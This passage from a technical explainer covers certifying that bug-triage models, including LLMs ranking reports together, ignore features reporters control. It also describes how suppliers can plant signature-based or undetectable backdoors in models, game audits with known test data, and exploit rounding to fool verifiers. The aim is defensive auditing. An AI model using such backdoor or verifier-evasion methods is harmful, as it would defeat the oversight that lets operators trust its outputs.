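Flooding also harms other reports. A report with a 0.60 chance of inspection in the evenly spaced queue would drop to about 0.28, without being changed itself, if an adversary added 100 new reports with the same score. That is below the minimum of 0.36 in the earlier example, because the bound covers only changes to reports already in the queue. A limit on scores still helps, because tone alone cannot lift a trivial report to that score. But an adversary with one serious bug could flood the queue by describing it in 100 different ways.

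### Models that read several reports together

So far, one report could affect another only by taking its place. When a language model reads 20 reports in one prompt and ranks them, one report can affect the others more directly. For example, a comment in it that calls the others duplicates could lower all their scores. The certificates for CertDR and RobustMask do not cover this, because they assume that the score of the document in place K stays the same when someone changes a lower-ranked document. That holds only if the model scores each document separately.

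If a model scores reports together, the certificate must account for the effect of every hostile report on every score. Suppose the controlled features of a report can change its own score by at most 0.2 and each other score in the batch by at most 0.05. If 19 of 20 reports are hostile, they can lower the honest report's score by up to 0.95. Each hostile report's score can also rise by up to 1.1, with 0.2 from its own features and 0.9 from the other 18 hostile reports. The honest report is therefore guaranteed to stay first only if it leads by more than 2.05 points. If the model scored each report separately and the adversary could not change the honest one, a lead of just over 0.2 would be enough.

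Comparing reports two at a time limits how much hostile reports can reorder honest ones. If the company ranks reports by how many comparisons they win, a hostile report can change only the comparisons that include it. Ten hostile reports can therefore change at most ten of an honest report's 999 results, and two honest reports keep their order if their win counts differ by more than 20. This holds however strongly hostile text affects the model. But the hostile reports may still win all their own comparisons and take the first ten places. Comparing every pair among 1,000 reports also takes 499,500 runs of the model.

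Deleting the controlled features still gives exact invariance for a model that reads reports together, provided that the company deletes them from every report in the batch. If it deleted them only from the report being scored, that report's score would still depend on what the other reporters wrote.

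## Proxies, side effects and features that are not irrelevant

Every certificate described so far depends on a hand-written list that assigns each part of a report to r or to a. A proof that f(r, a) = f(r, a′) can be correct even if the list is wrong. The list may leave out something an adversary controls, treat two features as separate when one edit changes both, or assign a feature that ought to affect the score to a. The company therefore has to test the list as well as the model.

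### Proxies

Suppose the company deletes each reporter's name and affiliation. A well-known laboratory may still write all its reports from one template, and a model trained on past reports can learn to associate that template with serious bugs. The template is then a proxy for the affiliation. A verifier that changes only the affiliation will pass this model. Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings (2021), in *Attribute Privacy*, cite attacks showing that models learn sensitive attributes even after developers have censored them, and conclude that deleting the attributes is not enough. Their remedy protects facts about a whole dataset, such as the share of a hospital's patients who have a disease, so it doesn't apply to single reports.

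A proxy for race or sex is a problem in fairness research even if nobody can manipulate it, but in triage it matters who can change the proxy. Anyone can copy a template, so writing style belongs in a, the features the adversary controls. If the laboratory mostly finds bugs in one product, the product is also a proxy for affiliation. But a reporter can't move a bug from one product to another, so the model can use the product without giving reporters any influence.

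Correlation also weakens guarantees that cover one feature at a time. Suppose that changing feature i alone changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^cᵢ. Aliakbarpour, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Feature-Specific Data Protection via Bayesian Coordinate Differential Privacy*, point out that even cᵢ = 0 does not stop the output from revealing feature i, because other features may carry the same information. Their definition instead compares all inputs that have one value of the feature with all inputs that have another. For a yes-or-no feature it requires

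Pr[M(x) ∈ S | xᵢ = yes] ≤ e^bᵢ · Pr[M(x) ∈ S | xᵢ = no],

and the same with "yes" and "no" swapped. They prove that this holds with

bᵢ = cᵢ + ln(1 + q(e^C − 1)),

where C is the sum of the exponents for the other features. The number q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how differently the other features are distributed in the two groups.

For example, the company might delete the laboratory box, so that cᵢ = 0, and add noise with a factor of 3 to a feature that detects the template. The factor for the deleted box is then 1 + 2q. It is 1 if the template and the box are unrelated, 2 if q is 0.5, and 3 if the template always reveals the box, in which case the deleted feature has no more protection than the noisy one. Protecting one feature strictly therefore requires nearly the same protection for everything closely correlated with it. As the correlation grows, the guarantee approaches the ordinary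 kind, which treats all features alike.

This formula describes honest reporters. q comes from how features occurred together in past reports, but an adversary who controls both the box and the template can set them in any combination, so the factor is 3 whatever q is. A high q is still a useful warning for the company to check whether reporters can change the correlated feature.

### Erasing a feature from an embedding

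A language model turns a report into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before it computes a score. No single number holds the reporter's affiliation, so the company can't remove the affiliation by deleting one number. Concept erasure changes the whole embedding to prevent anyone from predicting the affiliation from it.

The best-known method, LEACE, does this for linear predictors, which add up the numbers with fixed weights. *LEACE* (2023) proves that three conditions are equivalent:

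- The average embedding is the same for every value of the feature.
- No number in the embedding has any covariance with the feature.
- No linear predictor of the feature does better than the best constant guess, under any convex measure of error.

If the groups have the same average embedding and error is measured by a convex function, no linear predictor does better than a constant guess. This is because a linear predictor's average error is at least as large as it would be if every embedding were replaced by its group's average, which would make all the embeddings identical. LEACE rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the directions correlated with the feature, and undoes the rescaling. No other linear edit that meets the conditions changes the embeddings less, measured by the average squared change.

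A nonlinear model can still recover the feature. Suppose one number in the embedding is 0 for every report with a ticked box, and +1 or −1 equally often for the rest. Both groups average 0, so LEACE has nothing to correct in this number, but its square is 0 when the box is ticked and 1 when it isn't.

This happens with real embeddings too. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to embeddings of face photographs from four image models, using 85 pairs of attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones. They measured recovery by AUC, the chance that a predictor scores a random photograph with the attribute above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. On new photographs, linear predictors scored 0.54 to 0.55 and small neural networks scored 0.86 to 0.90. A linear predictor trained and tested on the data used to fit LEACE scored exactly 0.5, but the theorem guarantees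 that result, so it doesn't show how well LEACE works on new data.

Nonlinear erasure has improved since LEACE, though mostly without proofs. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested erasers on embeddings from the language model BERT. After the best earlier method was applied, nonlinear predictors of the erased feature were still 8 to 14 percentage points more accurate than always guessing its most common value. Their method, Obliviator, reduced the predictors' accuracy to near that baseline. It repeatedly retrains a network to reduce a measure of statistical dependence that, with suitable settings, is zero only if the embedding and the feature are independent. But training only makes an estimate of this measure small on a sample, which doesn't prove that the measure itself is zero.

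*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) calls the problem largely open. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) finds that earlier nonlinear methods offer only limited guarantees and proposes one with stronger guarantees.

Even perfect independence between a model's output and a feature does not guarantee exact invariance. Suppose that half of all reports reproduce a crash, half have a ticked box, and the two are unrelated, and that a model flags a report if exactly one of the two is true. It flags half the ticked reports and half the others, so its output is independent of the box, yet changing the box would reverse every decision. He et al. use the same construction to show that an embedding can hide a feature completely until someone learns a second fact.

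### One edit can change several features

Exact invariance compares two inputs that differ only in a. A reporter edits a document, though, and the company's code computes the features from the result. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, studied this gap for Android malware. If a program has features x and an attacker wants to change them by d, the edited program will in general have features

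x + d + η,

where η contains the side-effect features. For instance, adding a call to a system function also requires valid parameters and imported code, which have features of their own. Nobody can feasibly compute η in advance for every program, and the same addition can have different side effects in two programs.

The number of changed features is a poor measure of an attacker's effort, because one piece of transplanted code brings many features with it. A certificate that covers a change to five features may not cover even a single edit. Pierazzi and colleagues attacked an ordinary malware detector and a hardened one, which spreads its weights so that an attacker has to change more features. They evaded both with every malicious app on which their editing tool ran without errors.

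The same can happen in the triage queue. Suppose a report with a reproducible crash scores 6.7 plus 0.2 for each affected version, up to five. The formula doesn't use length, so a verifier proves exact invariance to length. But the program that counts the affected versions searches the report for version numbers. The reporter behind X pads the text with an old changelog that mentions four more versions.

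| Version of report X | Words | Versions counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 300 | 1 | 6.9 |
| Longer text, same version count (covered by the proof) | 900 | 1 | 6.9 |
| Padded with the list of changes | 900 | 5 | 7.7 |

If the cutoff for the top 50 is 7.3, as in the earlier example, the padding gets X read. The proof is still correct, because length itself has no effect. The company mistakenly treated the number of versions as substantive even though a reporter could change it.

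The company can look for such mistakes by making realistic edits to a sample of reports and rerunning the feature-extraction code. If any field in r changes, the split is wrong, but an untested edit might change one even if these edits don't. It is safer to move into a every field that an edit could conceivably affect, though this leaves the model with fewer substantive features. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack on a real object can succeed only if some allowed change to its features succeeds, so a certificate that covers all allowed feature changes also covers the side effects.

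### A causal definition

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define invariance in a way that includes side effects. Let Z be something that should not affect the score, such as how badly the reporter wants the bounty. Let X(z) be the report that the same person would have written about the same bug if Z had been z. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if, with probability 1,

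f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′.

Z doesn't have to be part of the input. An eager reporter may write a longer, angrier report that lists more versions, and the score has to stay the same when length, tone and the number of versions change together. A score that is exactly invariant to length could still rise because of the extra versions, as it did for X.

However, counterfactual invariance may not protect against someone who changes features one at a time. Suppose eager reporters write twice as many exclamation marks and twice as many sentences as they otherwise would. A model that uses only the ratio of exclamation marks to sentences is counterfactually invariant to eagerness, but a reporter can still change its score by adding only exclamation marks.

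Veitch and colleagues show that a model counterfactually invariant to Z can use only the part of the input that Z does not influence. This can exclude good evidence. In their example, an enthusiastic reviewer writes a more detailed and therefore more helpful product review. Similarly, an eager bug reporter may test more carefully, and a model invariant to the reporter's eagerness would have to ignore the results.

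Nobody can check the definition directly, because each bug has only one report by a given person in a given mood. Veitch and colleagues instead derive statistical tests that every counterfactually invariant model must pass. The right test depends on what causes what:

- If the severity of the bug shapes the text, as when a laboratory measures severity independently, eager and indifferent reporters should get the same distribution of scores among equally severe bugs.
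- If the text shapes the label, as when the label is the rating staff gave after reading the report, the two groups should get the same distribution of scores overall. This assumes that the choice of training reports did not depend on both eagerness and the rating.

These conditions generally conflict, so a company that enforces the wrong one may discard useful information and still not get an invariant model. Even the right test can only show that a model is not invariant. The model that flags a report when exactly one of two facts is true is not invariant, but it would pass the overall test because its scores have the same distribution whether or not the box is ticked.

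### When the controlled feature carries real information

The definitions so far assume that a model should ignore the controlled feature a, but a feature that people could fake may still be useful, as the laboratory box was. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 daily reports are serious, and the controlled feature is whether the narrative explains the cause of the bug.

| Crash reproduces (r) | Narrative explains the cause (a) | Reports | Serious reports |
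|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 50 | 40 |
| Yes | No | 50 | 10 |
| No | Yes | 100 | 20 |
| No | No | 800 | 30 |

A model that uses both features puts the 50 reports in the top row first, and staff find 40 serious bugs a day. A model guaranteed to ignore the narrative can't separate the first two rows, so staff read 50 of those 100 reports and find an average of 25 serious bugs a day, 15 fewer than without the guarantee.

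If the 40 people with trivial bugs in the second row all paste in a generated explanation, the model that uses both features puts 90 reports in its top group. Only 40 of those are serious, so staff who read 50 find about 22 serious bugs. A model that ignores the narrative would therefore help staff find more serious bugs overall only if such attacks happened on more than about 84% of days. That may be plausible, because people tend to copy a trick that works.

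Linear erasure can do more damage than ignoring the feature. In the earlier example of the laboratory box, 25% of ticked reports are serious, but only about 5% of the others. If serious reports score 8 on average and trivial ones score 3, ticked reports average about 4.3 and the others about 3.3. LEACE makes these averages equal for every linear score. To keep the five-point gap between serious and trivial reports in both groups, the model then has to score ticked reports about one point below equally serious reports without a tick.

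He and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the feature is associated with the correct answer, an embedding that hides the feature from linear predictors both overall and among cases with the same answer must also lose its linear information about the answer.

One experiment used 19,237 chest X-rays to measure how much erasing a feature reduces a model's ability to detect a collapsed lung. The erased feature was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. About 88% of images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. LEACE cut the AUC of a linear detector from 0.907 to 0.731, but that of a small neural network fell by only 0.021. A variant that erases the tube only among images with the same diagnosis kept the linear detector's AUC at 0.865. After either version, nonlinear models could still detect tubes among patients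 with the same diagnosis, with an AUC of about 0.77.

### Models that ignore too much

A certificate can even prove that a model makes mistakes. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed this with a handwritten-digit classifier that was proven to label 87% of test images correctly even if an adversary changes every pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They looked for changes within that limit that turn one digit into another. A program generated 100 images with such changes, guided by the nearest image of a different digit, and one of the researchers made 50 more by hand. Forty people then labeled the digits.

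For 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones, at least 70% of the people labeling each image agreed on a new digit. The classifier usually still gave the original digit. On the program's images, it matched the original label 96% of the time but the human label only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it matched the human label 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but the people who chose the limit of 0.4 had assumed that changes within that limit never alter the digit.

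On the digits that people read differently, every robust model that Tramèr and colleagues tested agreed with people less often than an ordinary model did. Standard accuracy tests miss the problem because the test set contains no such images. Training the robust models on slightly rotated and shifted digits reduced their errors, but they still did worse than an ordinary model.

In triage, the corresponding mistake is to make the model ignore a relevant fact because the reporter supplied it. Suppose the company makes its model exactly invariant to the claim that an attacker needs no account. A flaw that anyone on the internet can exploit then gets the same score as an otherwise identical one that only administrators can exploit. This error harms honest reporters even when there is no adversary.

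### Whether tone is a feature

Writing f(r, a) assumes that the company can replace a with any other value without changing r. This is easy when a is a tick box, but harder when a is the tone of a text. Veitch and colleagues describe topic, tone and writing quality as abstract, unlabeled parts of a text, and consider it unrealistic to list all such parts. Tone can also be hard to separate from substance. "It crashes constantly" might be an expression of annoyance or a claim about how often the crash occurs.

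Emphasis is even harder to deal with, because two reports can contain the same facts in a different order. One might open with the theft of customer data and mention only in its last line that the attacker needs an administrator's password, while the other does the reverse. Both would produce the same list of facts, but a model may score them differently, just as comments that contained no facts changed the decisions of typed decision models.

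Having a language model extract the facts for a small program to score doesn't solve this, because the tone may affect which facts the model extracts.

Certificates over words or tokens, like those for ranked text above, avoid defining tone by limiting which words can change. Consider three sentences:

- "An attacker can read any file without logging in."
- "An attacker can read any file after logging in."
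- "Anyone who reaches the server can open every document, no account needed."

The second differs from the first by one word and describes a much less serious flaw. The third means the same as the first but shares hardly any words with it. A certificate for one-word changes would therefore force the model to treat the first two alike, while still letting it treat the third differently from the first.

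A better measure of distance between texts would be hard to find. An ideal measure would place every input closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding it is as hard as the classification task itself. With such a measure, the company could keep one example of each severity class and give each new report the class of the nearest example, so it would no longer need the triage model.

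A certificate over words proves that the output stays the same on a defined set of texts. To conclude that tone has no effect, the company also needs evidence that the set includes the changes of tone an adversary would make and excludes changes of substance. People would have to judge samples of rewritten reports to provide that evidence, so the claim about tone would remain statistical even if the claim about words were proved mathematically.

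## From a certificate to a deployed system

Most of the proofs so far require the model's weights, its training code or control over its inputs. An outside auditor often has none of these and can only send reports to a scoring service and read the scores. A company with a valid proof must still run the model on real hardware, surround it with other code, and replace it when a new version arrives.

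### What an auditor can learn from queries

The earlier figure of 0.3% for 1,000 clean tests follows from a general rule. If a random rewrite of the controlled part changes the output with probability p, the chance of n clean tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). The auditor can reject, at 95% confidence, every p that makes this chance smaller than 0.05. Since ln 20 is about 3, the result is

p < 3/n.

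Passing even a million random tests is little evidence that a model will ignore rewrites an adversary picks. The model might give a top score to any report containing one particular 12-letter string. Random text would almost never contain that string, but a reporter who knows it would get a top score every time.

Junta testing deals with a harder case, in which the auditor doesn't know which features the model uses. A k-junta is a function that depends on at most k of its input variables. Under the definition in *Classes Testable with O(1/ε) Queries for ε Below an n-Independent Threshold* (Bshouty and Haddad, 2026), a tester must accept every k-junta with probability at least 2/3 and reject, also with probability at least 2/3, any function that differs from every k-junta on at least a fraction p of inputs. The tester may give either answer for any other function.

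Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Distribution-free Junta Testing*, describe a simple tester for yes-or-no features:

1. Draw a random input and flip a random selection of the features not yet known to matter.
2. If the output changes, flip only half of the selection and query again. The output must change between two of the three inputs that differ by half the selection, so keep that half and repeat until one feature remains. Add it to the list of features that matter.
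3. Reject if the list grows beyond k features. Accept if it has not done so after a set number of rounds.

With 1,000 features, each search takes at most about 10 extra queries. Better testers search over groups of features, so their query count doesn't depend on the number of features. In the table, O and Ω leave out constant factors, and Õ also leaves out logarithmic ones.

| Setting | Queries |
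|---|---|
| All inputs equally likely | O(k log k + k/p) or O(k·2ᵏ + 1/p) |
| Unknown distribution of inputs, each query may depend on earlier answers | Õ(k/p) |
| Unknown distribution, all queries fixed in advance | at least Ω(2^(k/3)) |
| Any tester | at least Ω(1/p) |

The second formula in the first row is Bshouty and Haddad's new result, which is better when p is very small. The second row comes from *Almost Optimal Distribution-free Junta Testing* (2019) and the third from Chen and colleagues.

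An auditor who knows which features are controlled can use a simpler test: send the model pairs of reports with the same r and independently drawn values of a, and check whether the answers differ. Suppose that for a given r the model answers "yes" for a share q of the possible values of a. The best rule that ignores a would disagree with the model on a share min(q, 1 − q), while two random values get different answers with probability 2q(1 − q), which is at least as large. So if the model differs from every rule that ignores a on at least a share p of inputs, the auditor needs about 3/p pairs to detect this with 95% confidence.

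No query strategy removes the factor 1/p. If changing a affects the model's output on only one input in a billion, the auditor needs on the order of a billion queries to notice. A rejection can be much more conclusive than an acceptance. The tester in Zhang (2019), *Near-Linear Regimes for One-Sided Distribution-Free Junta Testing*, never rejects a k-junta, and when it rejects a model, it identifies k + 1 separate groups of features that each changed the output. Anyone can repeat the queries that revealed those changes. An acceptance shows only that the model is probably close to a k-junta.

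### Testing a claimed ε

Audits of a multiplicative bound are one-sided in the same way. Suppose the company claims that randomised response limits the influence of the laboratory box to a factor of 3, which means ε = 1.10. An auditor runs one report 10,000 times with the box ticked and 10,000 times without. The model flags it in 40% of the first runs and 10% of the second, perhaps because a bug lets the true value past the noise. After allowing for sampling error, the auditor can be 95% confident that the two probabilities are at least 39.0% and at most 10.6%. By the definition of the bound,

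ε ≥ ln(0.390/0.106) ≈ 1.30,

so the company's claim is false. If the guarantee includes a δ, the auditor subtracts it from the larger probability first.

A ratio of 2 would have been consistent with the claim but would not have proved it, because the true ε is the largest such logarithm over every report, every pair of settings and every set of outcomes, and the auditor has examined only one report. The number of runs also limits what an audit can show. A model that flags a report exactly when the box is ticked has no finite ε, but zero flags in 10,000 runs with the box unticked are compatible with a flag probability of up to about 3 in 10,000, so the audit could show only that ε is at least about 8. Each run also needs a fresh random draw, so a company that stores and reuses its first result would have to let the auditor bypass the store.

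### Backdoors that queries cannot find

A dishonest supplier can make the violating inputs infeasible to find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, do this with digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can produce a signature for any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but cannot forge one. In the triage queue, the backdoor would work as follows:

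1. The supplier trains an honest model f that ignores a.
2. It adds a second component that checks whether a contains a valid signature of r.
3. If there is no valid signature, the combined model returns f's score. If there is one, it returns whatever score the supplier has chosen.
4. A reporter who can predict r pays the supplier for a signature and pastes it into the report.

In the paper's example, a bank buys a loan classifier, and the supplier then charges applicants to change a few low-order digits in their applications.

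The combined model violates exact invariance for every r, because every r has a signature. But finding a single violation without the key requires forging a signature. The construction assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert, and much of cryptography already depends on this assumption. Under it, no efficient auditor limited to queries can distinguish the combined model from f, so any test that accepts f will accept the backdoored model almost as often. Queries alone therefore cannot certify exact invariance when a is long enough to hold a signature. If a is a single tick box, it cannot hold one, and the auditor can check any given report by trying both settings.

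An auditor who reads the weights may recognise the signature check, because this construction does not hide it. The paper's second construction stays hidden even from an auditor who inspects all the weights and the training data. It applies to networks whose first layer computes random cosine features. The supplier follows the agreed training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers. Telling the result from an untampered network would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. Adding one secret vector to any input flips the answer, but anyone who sees an input before and after the change can work out the vector and reuse it.

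Even with access to the weights, a verifier that runs in a reasonable time must treat honest and backdoored versions of such networks almost alike. A sound verifier never certifies a backdoored network, so it can hardly ever certify an honest one either. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a roadblock to certifying robustness. They also show how to rewrite any network, with one more layer, so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged, which means further training may not remove a backdoor.

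A malicious supplier cannot break guarantees that hold for every possible model. If the company deletes *a*, the part of the input the adversary controls, the signature never reaches the model. Randomised response on a tick box limits the box's influence whatever the supplier has hidden. Smoothing still keeps answers stable under small changes, but *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) points out that a malicious supplier can make the model wrong throughout the neighbourhood of a chosen input, in which case the stable answer is wrong.

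That paper also gives a way to remove some backdoors without detecting them. The method adapts an idea from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program should add numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on some inputs. To find x + y, the user draws a random u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the two results. The program almost never adds x and y directly, so an attacker gains nothing by corrupting that one answer. Repeating the procedure and taking a majority vote makes errors rare. The machine-learning version requires the correct answers to have a known structure, such as being close to a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. Nobody has shown that the severity of software bugs has such a structure.

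*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) strengthens the attack by showing how to plant backdoors in deep networks that remain nearly impossible to detect even with unlimited computing power and all the weights. The first layer must be a fixed random compression of the input, and the later layers must roughly preserve distances. Anyone who knows a secret vector can then add it to an input with almost no effect on the output. Because this backdoor hides differences that should change the output, in triage it would threaten the model's response to r, and a proof of invariance to a would not catch it. The paper also reports a weakness in the 2022 cosine backdoor: an attacker without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as those the backdoor provides.

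A reporter who can only plant training data has less power than a supplier. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a backdoor installed only through the labels of training examples cannot have a trigger rule that is both easy to install and infeasible to learn. The training procedure learned the rule from labelled examples, so a defender with equally many examples can learn it by running the same procedure. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the defender could reconstruct the rules that the attacker could install. The result assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, and it doesn't help anyone discover that a backdoor exists.

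### Audits with known test data

Some suppliers want to prove a property of their model while keeping the model secret. They can publish a commitment, which fixes the model without revealing it, and then give an auditor a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed model met a standard on the audit data and reveals nothing else. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model can pass such an audit, with every proof correct, and fail on new data.

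The attack works only if the supplier sees the audit data before committing to a model. The supplier builds a training set from the audit records, correctly labeled, and adds near-copies of each record with wrong labels. A decision tree trained on this set classifies the audit records correctly and almost everything else incorrectly. One such model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on fresh data from the same distribution. A similar attack on fairness audits made the difference in outcomes between two groups close to zero on the audit data and close to the maximum on fresh data.

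Proving that the training ran correctly doesn't help, because the training did run correctly. Comparing the training data with the audit data doesn't help much either, since the supplier can add copies of the audit records to the training data until a standard statistical test finds no difference.

Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three are vulnerable as designed. The other three don't specify when the supplier sees the audit data, but they suggest using public datasets, which would make the attack possible.

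The remedy is for the supplier to commit to a model before the auditor draws fresh test data, independently of the model and its training data. Suppose the auditor accepts a model whose measured error is at most t + δ, where t is the target error and δ is a margin for sampling error. With n test records, a model whose true error exceeds t + 2δ then passes with probability at most 2e^(−2nδ²). For δ = 0.02, 10,000 records keep this probability below 1 in 1,000. Halving δ requires four times as many records for the same bound.

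Fresh data corrects the average but doesn't protect against inputs an adversary chooses, so a model with a signature backdoor would still pass. Using fresh data also isn't an option for proofs of private training, where the supplier has to choose the data. A supplier can follow the private training procedure exactly but include ten copies of one person's record, and by group privacy the guaranteed ε for that person is then ten times what the certificate states. Luck and colleagues suggest having each person sign their own record so that a supplier can't pass off copies as different people, but they leave an efficient version to future work.

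### Rounding errors

Proofs usually treat a model as a function on exact real numbers, but computers round. A small example shows how this can defeat a proof of exact invariance. Let a be 0 or 1, and let

f(r, a) = r + [(2²⁴·a + 1) − 2²⁴·a − 1].

The bracket is always zero in exact arithmetic, so a verifier can prove that f ignores a. Many models use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1, so the computer rounds it to 2²⁴. When a = 1, the bracket is then −1, and ticking the box lowers the score by one point. The error disappears with 64-bit numbers, or if the computer does the additions in another order.

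*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) used this principle to build networks that behave normally in theory but change their answers on a chosen kind of hardware or software. These networks misled every verifier it tested. Verifying in exact arithmetic doesn't solve the problem, because the deployed network still rounds. One possible solution is to run the model in fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors have a known limit.

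Rounding can also invalidate certificates for ordinary models. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched just inside certified radii for inputs that changed the model's output. They succeeded for over half of random linear classifiers and up to 15% of the time for a neural network that reads handwritten digits. They succeeded less often, but still sometimes, when they also ruled out rounding errors in measuring the size of the change. Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius isn't reliable, because the error grows with the number of features and operations. They recommend interval arithmetic, which rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up.

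Floating-point rounding can also invalidate randomized smoothing certificates. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) built a classifier that subtracts 210/255 from its input, adds it back, and checks whether the result equals the original. Noisy copies of 210/255 nearly always pass this check, while noisy copies of 0 pass only 46% of the time. The smoothed classifier therefore gives the two points different answers, yet the usual procedure certifies a radius of 1.26 around 210/255, which includes 0, about 0.8 away.

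For ordinary image classifiers, Voráček and Hein found almost no difference between the usual certificates and those from a corrected procedure, which takes hardly any extra time. The risk comes mainly from suppliers who exploit the flaw in the usual procedure. Voráček and Hein constructed a classifier that gets a certified radius of 3 for each of 1,000 test images, even though every image has an adversarial example within a distance of 1.

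Differential privacy can leak in a related way, because the last digits of a noisy number can reveal the original value. A company that adds Laplace noise to a report's length needs an implementation designed to prevent this. Randomised response on a tick box avoids the problem because it outputs only "yes" or "no".

### Sampling, randomness and surrounding code

With the usual limit of 0.1% on the chance that a smoothing certificate is false, a company that certifies 1,000 reports a day could issue one false certificate a day on average. To keep the chance of any false certificate in a year below 5%, it would have to lower the limit to about 1 in 7 million. The stricter limit shrinks the certified radius only slightly, from 3.81σ to 3.60σ if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same answer.

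The same report can also get different scores on different runs, because parallel hardware may add numbers in a varying order. Szász and colleagues argue that a proof should cover every result that can occur, and they know of no verifier that is sound in this sense. This variation violates the Provenance Gate's assumption of determinism and complicates audits. If the score differs after an auditor changes *a*, the auditor must also rerun the unchanged report several times to find out whether *a* caused the difference.

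As with the program that counted affected versions, code that runs before the model can reintroduce an influence that the proof excludes. In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) study intrusion detectors that receive traffic data only after other code has filled in missing values, encoded categories and rescaled numbers to run from 0 to 1. Suppose the triage company rescales crash counts by dividing by the day's highest count. A report with 5 crashes gets the value 0.5 if the highest count is 10. If an adversary submits a program that crashes the software 1,000 times, the same report's value drops to 0.005. A proof that starts from the rescaled numbers would not cover this change. The company can prevent it by choosing a fixed divisor when it certifies the model.

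Most certificates lapse when the model's weights change, and a new graphics card or numerical library can invalidate one by changing the rounding. A hosting service may also replace a model without telling its customers. Voráček and Hein give the extreme example of a model that answers 0 for the first million calls and 1 afterwards. It would get a smoothing certificate based on answers it no longer gives. A supplier can prevent silent replacement by committing to a model and proving that each answer came from it.

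Frequent updates make fresh test data scarce. If the company updates its model every week and each accuracy audit uses 10,000 new labelled reports, it needs 520,000 reports a year but receives only 365,000. If the company deletes the adversary-controlled features from the model's input, it doesn't need a new invariance proof for each version, though it would still have to check each version's accuracy.

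### Monitoring past decisions

A company can also look for violations while the model is in use. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) presents Clemont, a tool that stores every input and output. It compares each new input with earlier inputs within a set distance. If any of them got a clearly different output, it raises an alarm and shows staff the conflicting cases. For the triage queue, the distance should depend only on r, so that two reports of equivalent crashes count as close even if one is polite and the other furious.

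Clemont doesn't examine the model's weights, so it works for models far too large to verify. In tests it handled networks with more than 350 million parameters and took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per decision. Training models for robustness reduced alarms considerably, but many violations remained.

An alarm proves that the model is not globally robust, but a long run without alarms doesn't prove robustness. The monitor can catch a manipulated report only if a similar one has already arrived, which may not have happened if the attacker's bug is unusual. As with the Provenance Gate's alerts, a reporter can exploit the alarm if staff read every report that triggers it. The reporter can get a trivial bug read by submitting two versions of the report that the model scores differently.

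Staff who investigate an alarm may want to know which feature caused it. Feature-attribution methods score each feature's contribution to a decision. LIME, for example, runs the model on many altered copies of an input and fits a simpler model to the outputs. But some altered copies may be impossible, such as a network connection whose shortest packet is longer than its longest. El-Mahmoud and colleagues show that two models can agree on every possible input and still get different attributions, because their outputs differ on impossible ones. A dishonest supplier could use this to make a feature the adversary controls look unimportant. If the method queries the models only on possible inputs, two such models must get the same attributions.

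Their experiments covered 12 combinations of model and dataset. In six of them, standard LIME gave the same top features every time. When they changed how LIME draws its copies and repaired those that broke the rules of network traffic, the average overlap between repeated runs in those six cases fell from 1.0 to 0.575. In five of the 12, a measure of whether the attributions matched the model's behaviour changed sign. The experiments don't separate the effects of the repairs and the new sampling, but they show that an attribution can be perfectly repeatable and still depend on how the method draws its copies. Even an attribution based entirely on possible inputs describes the model's behaviour only on the copies tested, so a score of zero for tone would not prove that tone has no effect.
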